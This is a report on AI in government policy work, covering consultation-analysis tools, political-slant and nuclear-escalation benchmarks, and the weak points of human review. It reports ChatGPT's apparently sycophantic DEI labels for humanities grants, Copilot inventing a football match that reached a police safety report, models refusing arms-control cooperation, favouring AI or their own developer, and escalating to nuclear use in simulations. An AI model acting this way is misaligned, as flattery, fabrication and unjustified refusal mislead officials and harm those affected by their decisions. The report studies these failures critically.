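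That comparison favours Consult because both reviewers started from its labels and edited them. Suppose each reviewer leaves the labels unchanged on 80% of responses, independently of the other. Each then agrees with Consult on 80% of responses, but the reviewers agree with each other on only 64%, plus any where they make the same change. Unless they usually make the same corrections, Consult will look closer to each reviewer than they are to each other, even if many of its labels are wrong.

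Consult's scores varied widely on a separate batch of responses, submitted through a campaign website. When two people reviewed each response, Consult's F1 scores against them were 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 between the two people. In a later phase with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. The evaluation calls this encouraging but doesn't explain the increase. Clearer themes or different reviewers could have caused it, so 0.86 is weak evidence that Consult handles campaign responses well.

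The evidence on CAT is better because some of the people labelled responses without seeing its output. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.75 under this condition. CAT's kappa was 0.71, the same as in the worked example. When people corrected CAT's labels in live consultations, the F1 score was 0.93. Part of the gap may reflect anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. But the tests used different consultations, and the live test covered only 720 responses, so the gap doesn't measure anchoring precisely.

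CAT also had to find the themes itself. It found 124 of the 165 main themes that people had identified, or 75%. Only half of the themes it proposed matched a human one. The evaluation doesn't show whether the rest were invented or were real themes that people had missed or judged unimportant. These percentages are approximate because a model grader matched the themes, and its F1 score was about 0.8 when it was tested.

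None of this shows whether the tools find the rare arguments that matter most in US rulemaking. The benefits evaluation left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses when it compared rankings. CAT has a separate step for rare themes, and users kept most of the themes it found, but they started from CAT's own list. The blind test covered only main themes.

CAT gives users a confidence interval for how common each theme is. The department explains that this shows how much the figure would vary with a different sample of responses. The interval doesn't account for CAT's labelling errors, so the figure can be wrong even when the interval is narrow.

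### A category that nobody defined

All these scores depend on people knowing what belongs in each category. In March 2025, DOGE staff used ChatGPT to sort grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) without defining the category. The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon describes how the staff sorted the grants in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

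NEH staff had already rated each grant for its connection to subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, a DOGE employee with no background in the humanities or in grants, wanted to find more DEI-related grants among those that staff had marked as not applicable. For each one, he gave ChatGPT a short description rather than the full application and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with "Yes" or "No", followed by an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

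ChatGPT labelled a project on recovering damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses as DEI, on the grounds that the texts offered insight into Jewish thought. It gave the same label to a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and to a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. Its explanation for the plastics history repeated the project description and added "#DEI".

The prompt's wording made such false alarms likely, because almost any project about people relates "at all" to diversity on a loose enough reading. Nobody can calculate how many there were, because without a definition there is no right answer to compare the labels with. The explanations couldn't improve the labels, since each came after its label.

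McMahon suspected sycophancy, meaning that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and produced it. She based this on the repeated requests and the poor reasoning, but the vague question could also explain the answers. Testers could separate the two causes by giving ChatGPT a clear definition and running the descriptions again.

It is unclear how much the labels affected the outcome. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and spared only about 40 that the Biden administration had awarded. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, asked DOGE to keep grants whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, and DOGE refused. He testified that he hadn't known ChatGPT wrote the explanations and that some made no sense. DOGE spared so few grants that it seems to have wanted most of them gone regardless of the labels, so a perfect classifier might have changed little.

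McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She also ruled that DOGE had no authority to make them, which a better prompt would not have changed. She permanently blocked the cancellations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026).

Before using a model for such a task, an office could write a definition with examples of what to include and exclude, and have two people apply it separately to the same 100 cases. If they often disagree, the definition needs more work, and a model's labels would mean little. The prompt should also allow "unclear" as an answer and ask for the passage that supports each label, so that a reviewer can check the label quickly.

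### The case for using the tools

Human coders, who assign categories to text, are not a perfect standard either. In an earlier test of Consult, two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of responses, and their F1 score against each other was 0.81. The government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that, for a call for views on the water industry, the score between reviewers was 0.74, while Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82. An agency should therefore check how its own staff score against each other before it rejects a tool for scoring 0.75.

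Some consultations are also too large for people to read in full. The British government runs about 600 a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Reading 100,000 responses at one minute each would take one person about a year of full-time work. The Department for Transport says that in large consultations, human analysts sometimes read only a sample. Its guidance recommends building the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. If one response in a thousand makes a particular argument, a sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including it. A tool that processes every response could find the argument, but might still drop it when condensing the list of themes.

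The savings could be large, but the figures come from the teams that built the tools. The department estimates that CAT cuts the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation by 50% to 70%. An archived government page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, says that total spending on this work is about £20 million a year and that early tests suggested Consult could do the analysis 400 times more cheaply.

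The British tools seem well suited to showing ministers which concerns are common, because a few wrong labels usually change little in that use. US rulemaking is a harder case. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* proposes the test that checking a model's output must take less effort than doing the work, but leaves open whether comment review passes it. An agency using a model could have its lawyers read the full list of themes before the tool condenses it, and every comment that the tool marks as giving no reason. In the Scottish test, both the full list and those comments contained arguments that the final labels had missed.

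## Do models bring leanings of their own to policy questions?

A model can summarise the evidence accurately and still push officials in one direction when they ask what to do about it. Unlike sycophancy, this leaning appears no matter who asks, so two officials who compare answers may not notice it.

Leanings can enter at any stage of training. Hickok points out that models amplify the views that appear most often in their training text. The example conversations and ratings that developers use later can add other preferences. Outsiders usually can't tell which stage caused a leaning because developers disclose too little about how they train their models. A model's leanings can also spread further than one adviser's opinions, since many departments may use the same model.

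### How testers measure political slant

The simplest way to test a model for political leanings is a forced-choice questionnaire, in which the model must agree or disagree with statements about subjects such as tax or immigration, and testers place its answers on a political scale. These questionnaires take little effort to run and make models easy to compare. However, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests cover little of what people use models for. Officials rarely ask a model whether it agrees with a political statement. In a briefing, a slant is more likely to affect which evidence comes first and which objections the model leaves out.

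Paired prompts come closer to real work. Testers make the same request from two opposing sides, for example by asking the model to defend Democratic health policy and then Republican health policy. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. A model grader checks whether the two answers have similar depth and equally strong evidence. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets bullet points, the model scores badly.

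Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A model can score well by writing equally one-sided essays for both sides, but an official who asks for only one of the essays won't see the other. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but in only 46% of its responses.

OpenAI grades open-ended answers individually. Its test has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for political opinions presented as the model's own, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals, and language that dismisses or amplifies the user's view. The last category overlaps with sycophancy.

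GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect on bias than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is of little use to a policy office because it includes responses about topics like recipes and computer code. If 1% of responses concerned politics and all the biased ones were among them, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased.

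Researchers can also ask people to judge whether models' answers are slanted. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford's business school and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers. Prompting could make many models more neutral, and more users trusted the resulting answers. The study measured perceived slant, and readers may also perceive a slant in an accurate answer they dislike.

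### Who grades the models

Anthropic's main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which therefore graded its own answers. OpenAI likewise used GPT-5 to grade GPT-5. A grader may fail to detect a slant it shares with the model it is grading.

Anthropic partly checked for this by having GPT-5 grade a sample. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so consistent grading does not show that the grades were correct. In Anthropic's favour, it reported higher scores for two competitors than for its own models, and it published its prompts and grading instructions for others to use. OpenAI reported scores only for its own models.

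Neither set of scores applies directly to a government tool. Both tests mainly cover US politics, and OpenAI's leaves out web search. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its public website, which tells the model to be even-handed. Anthropic says system prompts can change the results noticeably, and an agency that builds its own tool on Claude may write a different one. The tested models are also from 2025, and later models could lean differently.

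### What would a neutral answer be?

A minister might ask a model whether a strict cap on rents would reduce the supply of rented homes. Most economists think it would, but many tenants' groups disagree. The answer a neutral model should give depends on how neutrality is defined.

Neutrality could mean equal treatment, with the model arguing both sides of a policy question equally well. The best reason for this standard is that nobody has to trust a developer to decide who counts as an expert, because people on each side can judge whether the model has described their position fairly. Equal treatment also suits a tool that taxpayers of every political view pay for.

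If neutrality means following expert consensus, the model would say that supply would probably fall and explain under what conditions. Officials commission evidence reviews to find out what the evidence supports, and giving both sides equal space can make research that mostly supports one side look evenly balanced. A model can also treat both sides equally and still be inaccurate. Grok 4 did very well on Anthropic's test, but Hickok reports that Grok has claimed there was a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust denial talking points. Those answers may have come from other versions, but a test of equal effort isn't designed to catch such claims. Relying on consensus also has problems, because experts can share a leaning and on many policy questions they have no consensus.

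The model could also decline to judge, describing the studies and leaving the conclusion to the minister, who answers to voters for the decision. This would limit the harm if a widely used model had a leaning that nobody had noticed. But the model would still have to choose which studies to describe, and a minister who wanted an assessment wouldn't get one. OpenAI counts refusals without a valid reason as a form of bias.

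In practice, developers combine these ideas. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The US procurement rule on unbiased AI also calls for models that are both truthful and neutral.

An office can avoid some of the conflict by separating questions of fact from questions of values. The briefing should follow the evidence on whether a rent cap reduces supply, but the model can leave the minister to decide whether lower rents for current tenants are worth having fewer homes to let. This doesn't help when people disagree about what the evidence shows or which experts to trust.

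### Escalation and restraint in foreign policy

Foreign-policy tests have the same difficulty, because experts often disagree about the right response to a crisis. So the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI measure what models tend to recommend without marking the answers right or wrong.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, the first benchmark by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), tested seven models that are now several generations old. It used 400 expert-written scenarios on escalation, intervention, international cooperation and alliances, and varied the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions. The models differed significantly only on escalation. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more restrained. In scenarios with three options,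 Llama 3.1 8B chose force 26 percentage points more often than the larger 70B version, so a result for one model may not hold for another from the same developer.

The benchmark also shows that the options in a forced-choice test can affect the result. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked inclined to escalate when it could only choose between using force and not using it. When it could also choose to threaten force, it mostly chose the threat.

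A newer benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times. In a crisis, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers.

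A model's restraint in a crisis did not predict its answers on other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time.

Some of these refusals may come from the question format. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. The original options offered only cooperation or no cooperation.

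The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. In the 2025 benchmark, by contrast, models tended to recommend more force to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. The benchmarks used different models and covered different weapons, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim that models favour a particular country. Differences between countries may also be reasonable. For example, in a sample of the nuclear answers, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

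Models seem much more willing to use nuclear weapons in a long simulated conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used nuclear weapons, at least tactical (battlefield) ones, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the list, and when the models backed down, they only reduced the violence.

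Part of the contrast with the 2% comes from the counting method. Payne's figures cover whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest of the difference is probably because the models were playing leaders in a conflict with an opponent who also escalated.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the situation. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the number of games is small and that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, an office that tests a model only on single questions about calm situations could miss a tendency that appears under pressure.

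### The same advice whatever the facts

In 2026, news reports said that models give businesses much the same strategic advice whatever their circumstances. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the study behind these reports, which was led by Esade Business School in Barcelona. The researchers ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In each simulation, the model had to choose between two competing priorities or approaches, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to replace workers or to help them.

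The seven models usually favoured the same side, although the researchers had expected the choices to vary with the details of each case. The preference often remained even after the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons. They think the models have picked up the positive and negative associations of management terms, so that "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated.

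A model that gives the same advice every time may still be right, since putting long-term growth first may suit most companies. To show that a model ignores the facts, testers need pairs of cases in which the facts favour opposite answers. One invented agency might have regional offices that duplicate each other's work, while another has a head office that is too slow to respond to local problems. Centralising would help the first agency and harm the second. If the model recommends giving more power to the regions in both cases, it is probably repeating popular advice.

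Models also tend to recommend AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), every model put AI among its top five recommendations more than half the time, and the effect was stronger in proprietary models than in open ones. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that language models will lead to human-level general AI by 2035. Some gave a higher figure when the question tagged their own developer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a figure about 3.9% lower when it tagged Google. An agency should therefore be especially careful about asking a model whether to buy AI or from whom.

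### What repeated runs can and cannot show

In the nuclear benchmark, all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. The table gives results for five of the eight models.

| Model | All five answers the same | Nuclear option in some runs but not others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
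| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Five matching answers is a demanding standard, because a model that picks the same option 90% of the time will pick it five times in a row only 59% of the time. The researchers also shuffled the options before each run, so some of the changes in answer reflect a preference for a position on the list. On the two-option arms-control questions, Llama chose whichever option came second 65% of the time. The last column is more worrying, because two officials could ask DeepSeek the same question and it could advise only one of them to make a nuclear threat.

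Repeated runs can't reveal a slant that affects every answer. Suppose a new rule would eliminate 1,000 jobs, but a model's estimates centre on 1,400, with a typical spread of 200 on either side. If an official averages 25 independent runs, the typical spread of the average is only 200/√25 = 40, so the estimate looks more certain even though it is still about 400 too high.

In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs agreed 99% of the time on whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, and nearly every answer was no. This agreement could reflect sound judgement or a shared leaning, and repeating the question can't show which. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in a crisis but also chose nuclear use most often. Asking several different models doesn't settle the matter either, because the seven models in the Esade study mostly leaned the same way.

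To find a shared slant, testers have to change something that should affect the answer, or something that shouldn't, and check whether the answer changes. They can reverse the facts, as with the two agencies, swap the political sides, or change the language. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Both CSIS benchmarks used only English, so their results may not hold for a government that works in another language. If a bilingual government gets different advice from the same file in its two languages, at least one answer reflects something other than the evidence, but the difference alone doesn't show which one.

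Testers also need to keep the evidence fixed, because a good model should change its answer when the facts change. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the early stages of that year's Middle East conflict, using only the information available at each point. The models first predicted rapid containment and later described a wider escalation. They were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones involving many parties.

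## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Agencies tend to cite the same safeguard against all of these failures: a person checks the output before anyone relies on it. The VA said this about its contract tool and DOGE about its deregulation tool, and in some cases the law requires such a check. But officials and consultants signed off on the reports with invented citations. Whether the safeguard works depends on how much work a check takes and whether anyone does it.

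### Supervising a model like a junior employee

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Harvard Journal on Legislation, April 2026) explains how such checking could work. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, compares a model to a law clerk or research assistant who is diligent and well informed but sometimes wrong. A manager gives an assistant like this clear instructions and reviews the work before using it. Ascher thinks a model needs this even more, because it lacks a person's judgement, grasp of context and professional accountability. He wants senior staff to also review any of the model's work that shapes the substance of a regulation.

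The comparison also limits which tasks an agency should give to a model. Ascher advises against using one where checking the answer takes as much work as doing the task. By that standard, a lawyer could ask a model whether a draft rule fits one judgment, but not whether it fits all relevant precedent.

In many other tasks, it is also usually easier to check that something exists than to check that nothing is missing. An official can confirm that at least one study found an effect by reading that study, but has to repeat the search to confirm that none did.

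Defenders of wider use can reply that governments already depend on work that nobody fully checks. A minister does not rerun the finance ministry's economic model, and a senior lawyer who signs a memo on precedent has rarely repeated the search behind it. Ascher's rule, if applied to people, would stop a manager from accepting a junior analyst's literature review. Ascher concedes that rubber-stamping and complacency exist in every hierarchical workplace.

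Full checking has never been the standard, but managers have reasons to trust people's unchecked work, and most of those reasons don't apply to a model. A manager learns which analysts are careless and can ask them how they searched. An analyst usually knows which part of a memo is weak and may face consequences for hiding it. A rushed memo also tends to look rushed, whereas a model's prose reads equally well whether its claims are right or wrong.

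An agency can replace some of that trust with measurement by running a tool on a hundred old cases with known answers, a test few managers would give a new employee. Ascher is unsure whether checking is practicable for public comments, but he allows for something similar there. An agency could have the model summarise the comments from a past rulemaking and compare the summary with its staff's analysis. It could also check whether a summary of new comments includes a sample that staff had independently judged significant.

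His rule would be more workable if it let an agency use a model for work that nobody can check item by item, provided the agency has measured the model's error rate on that task and can tolerate it. That condition is still hard to meet in US rulemaking, where a single missed comment can invalidate a rule. The agency would also have to measure the error rate again whenever the developer changes the model.

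### What checking costs

In a small British trial, checking and rewriting reduced the time a model saved. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, ran with two government departments between January and March 2024. Two junior researchers with similar experience separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK, with the same briefing and rules for including studies. One worked without AI, while the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two AI tools for finding papers.

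| Phase | Hours, human only | Hours, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidate studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

Before the revisions, the AI-assisted researcher was 36 hours ahead. The departments judged that researcher's first draft weaker, and revising it took 8.75 hours longer than revising the other draft. This cut the time saved by about a quarter, leaving a final saving of 23%.

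The AI-assisted researcher also took longer to select studies, because the other researcher had already read the candidates more closely while looking for them. Saving time on reading can therefore mean spending more time on checking later, because the reviewer knows the material less well. Ascher quotes a similar warning from law professor Bridget Dooling that if you skip the writing, "it's easy to skip the thinking".

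Egan and colleagues judged the two finished reviews similar in quality. Each explained six ways technology affects growth, and the researchers counted four as shared, but the matches are loose. Under "cost barriers", the human-only review said that larger firms can better absorb the high cost of technology, while the AI-assisted one said that new technology can lower costs and barriers to entry, particularly for smaller firms. Both may be true, but the first suggests that small firms need help to buy technology and the second that technology itself will help them.

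The reviews cited 38 studies between them and had only four in common. Some of the difference comes from the search tools, since the same query gave first pages with no results in common on Google Scholar and Elicit, one of the AI tools. Two people working without AI might also have chosen different studies, and only a second human-only review would show how different. A manager who received only one of these reviews could check every study in it and still not know what it had left out.

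The researchers call the trial a case study and say its results don't generalise. Only one person used each method, and the tools are now old. *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?*, a review of 56 studies, found that 45 reported time savings from screening titles and abstracts, but only six reported savings from assessing study quality and two from extracting data. An office should therefore not count on the trial's large saving in analysis until others have reproduced it.

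### How an invented football match reached a safety group

On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa hosted the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without any visiting fans. The city council's Safety Advisory Group, which gives specialist advice on events, had told Villa to allocate them no tickets, mainly because of information from West Midlands Police. The police later gave the group a written report that said Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, reports that a member of the force traced the claim to a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

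The invented match did not cause the original ban, which the group first advised on 16 October. The report was for the group's meeting on 24 October. But the group's chair wanted to consider the issue afresh at that meeting and to rely on the report, and the ban stood. Other AI output could have influenced the first decision. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, found that a police letter of 10 October included claims from an AI search about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in 2024. However, Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October.

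Several people could have stopped the match from being used, but none did. According to the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), a staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The commander who prepared the report included the match, and the force's most senior level approved the report. The advisory group then accepted the report without, in the committee's view, challenging it enough.

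Two other checks did not cover the claim. Some of the report's material did not go through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing it. The national football policing unit reviewed the force's intelligence and decision-making, but its review was dated 21 October, before the police submitted the report.

Even after MPs knew the match was fictitious, they had trouble finding out where it came from. On 1 December, Chief Constable Craig Guildford told them it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On 6 January he attributed it to a Google search and said the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not misled it intentionally, because nobody had told him about Copilot, but criticised him for not finding out.

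Anyone could have checked the match in a few minutes by looking up Maccabi's past fixtures, so Ascher's rule would have allowed the police to use a model for this question. The error seems to have got through because each person in the office assumed that someone else had checked. Nobody had authorised the use of Copilot, and the force's leaders did not know about it at first, so a rule that people must check AI output would not have prompted them to check this claim.

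They had other reasons to be suspicious. The police letter of 10 October said that Amsterdam had deployed 2,000 officers, but the report two weeks later said 5,000 over several days. Dutch police told the inspectors that the true figure was 1,200. Guildford later called the 5,000 a "professional assumption", so this error at least seems to have come from a person. The report also said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police said that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by pro-Palestinians.

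Cooke blamed confirmation bias, people's tendency to accept evidence that fits what they already believe. The force had come to see the visiting fans as the main danger, so a false claim about them drew less scrutiny than it should have. Replacing the model would not have fixed this bias. The force later suspended its use of Copilot "until further notice", The Jewish Chronicle reported. By August 2026 the IOPC was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and the staff member, but had not reached findings against any of them.

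### How many errors get through

Cases like this one are weak evidence of how often review fails, because errors that reviewers catch rarely make the news. Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, at first mostly with pilots, and they distinguish two forms. One is following a machine's wrong advice, as when an official keeps an invented match in a report. The other is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an official overlooks a legal objection because the comment summary omits it.

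In the Department for Transport's tests of its consultation tool, people agreed with the tool more when they started from its labels, which hints at a bias towards accepting its output. But the tests can't show what share of false statements an official would catch in a briefing.

A worked example shows why that share matters. Suppose a briefing contains 50 claims, each with a 4% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of errors. The chance that a given claim is wrong and gets through is 0.04 × 0.30 = 1.2%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

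1 − (1 − 0.012)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.988⁵⁰ ≈ 45%.

The review lowers the share of briefings with at least one false claim from 87% to almost half. To bring that down to 5%, the reviewer would need to catch about 97% of false claims. The calculation leaves out omissions, which make a briefing worse even when all 50 of its claims are true.

A second reviewer helps a great deal if the two miss errors independently. If each catches 70% of errors, both miss the same error only 9% of the time, and the chance that at least one error survives falls from 45% to about one in six. In practice, two people who read the same text tend to miss the same things. Suppose a fifth of the errors can be found only by opening the sources, which neither reviewer does, and each catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, but adding the second reviewer lowers the chance of a surviving error only to 35%.

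This is roughly what happened in Birmingham, where several people read or approved the same report but apparently none looked up the match. A second reviewer who starts from the sources will usually catch more errors than a reviewer who rereads the text.

### Review designs that help

An agency can make checking faster by linking every claim to the passage that supports it. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to find the evidence for each of 50 claims, a full check takes more than eight hours. If the reviewer can open each passage with one click and read it in two minutes, the check takes less than two hours. With such links, the West Ham claim in the police report would have had either no source or a link to a page that did not support it.

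The links have to lead to documents that exist outside the model. Thorne points out in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer may itself be generated, so it is not a reliable record of the process. Links also don't show what the model left out, and a hurried reviewer may treat a link as proof without opening it.

Reviewers should also see the prompts, as Ascher recommends. They can then spot leading questions, and if they see a prompt such as "find a source for this", they know which citation to check first. But this works only if people disclose that they used a model. The inspectorate's final report on the affair recommends that members of safety groups declare their use of AI and always have a person verify the output, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*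 (2026). Someone who uses a tool without permission has a reason to hide it, so an office should demand sources for important claims whether a person or a model wrote them.

To measure whether the review works, a tester adds known false claims to a draft and counts how many the reviewer finds. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of ordinary bags. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be about 48% to 85%.

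The count also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If the same reviewer found six real errors, and caught real errors at the same 70% rate, the draft probably contained about 6/0.7 = 8.6, so two or three are still there. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A misspelt name, for example, is easier to spot than a citation to a real study that doesn't support the claim. Testers should plant the errors in a copy of the draft, so that none of them reaches a minister.

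The fourth measure is to limit how much text a model produces. Ascher argues that an agency should use models only as fast as its staff can properly review the output. Suppose the reviewer in the example has two hours. With 50 claims, they have almost two and a half minutes for each and miss 0.6 errors on average. If the model triples the output to 150 claims, they have 48 seconds for each. If they then catch only 40% of the errors, they miss 3.6 on average, six times as many.

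Such limits make the most ambitious plans much less attractive. DOGE claimed that its housing tool made 1,083 decisions. If a lawyer needs half an hour to check each one against the statute, the checks take about 540 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for seven people. Ascher concludes that agencies should be extremely sceptical of proposals to automate most of a rulemaking task, because proper review would generally rule them out. A tool can still save time under such limits, but an agency should subtract the hours of checking from its estimate of the savings.

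## What do benchmarks for government work show?

Measuring a tool's error rate on old cases takes staff time, so officials often look for a published benchmark instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models. Several research groups have recently built benchmarks for policy and administration, but the scores are hard to interpret, partly because many policy questions have no agreed answer.

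### Four benchmarks

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyBench, a large set of questions on US and Chinese policy. *POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also uses Chinese and English policy texts, but its tasks are closer to office work. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of tests for government use in Dutch that the City of Amsterdam helped to build. In *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), models predict whether an AI policy will pass and whom it will help or harm.

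| Benchmark | Tasks | Size | Source of the correct answers | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyBench | Recalling, understanding and applying policy | About 21,000 questions | Policy documents, with questions partly written by models | 11, from 2024 and 2025 |
| POLIS-Bench | Finding and interpreting clauses, proposing solutions, judging compliance | 3,058 items, 558 of them for testing | Passages that a model picked out when it wrote each question | 15 |
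| Amsterdam suite | Factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost, openness about training data | Several tests, including two of 100 questions each on factuality | Mostly existing benchmarks | More than 30 |
| GPS-Bench | Passage of a policy, who is affected, whether they gain or lose | 1,233 policies, with 679 cases labelled by people | Official records and human annotators | GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, two Qwen models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

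On PolicyBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with an average of 66.3%. Every model did better at applying policy (66% to 80%) than at recalling it (42% to 62%). Weak recall need not matter much to an office whose tool can give the model the document. But about 37% of the questions ask the model to recall a date, an article number or a similar detail, such as the day a nuclear cooperation agreement with the Philippines took effect. Only 256 questions, about 1%, ask what someone should do in a given situation.

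Commercial models that reason before they answer gave the most consistent results on POLIS-Bench. The models generally had difficulty judging compliance. Yang and colleagues further trained small open models on 2,500 of the benchmark's items, and these models then matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4 series on several tasks.

In Amsterdam's tests, no model came first on every measure. Better answers cost more and used more energy, while social bias had little to do with either. Samson and colleagues also found that a model that answers many questions correctly doesn't necessarily flag the ones it can't answer.

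Le and colleagues score predictions of whether a policy will pass by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on policies that passed and policies that failed, so guessing scores 0.5. A model scored 0.80 when given only the policy and 0.89 when also given the events that led up to it. But a simple rule based only on jurisdiction scored 0.86, because some legislatures pass a far smaller share of their bills than others. Congress, for example, had enacted only 14 of the 558 AI-related bills in the federal records used to check the outcomes. Most of the model's apparent skill may therefore come from differences in passage rates between jurisdictions.

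The models were much worse at working out who would be affected. The best F1 score without extra training or examples was 0.39. When the researchers told them who was affected and asked only whether each party would gain or lose, the best score rose to 0.77.

### Where the correct answers come from

To write PolicyBench's recall questions, a language model blanks out a detail in a policy text, and that detail becomes the correct answer. Bao and colleagues get the wrong options by telling other models that the correct answer is wrong and asking for a different one. This produces tempting options, but a model could also give a second correct answer, which a person then has to catch.

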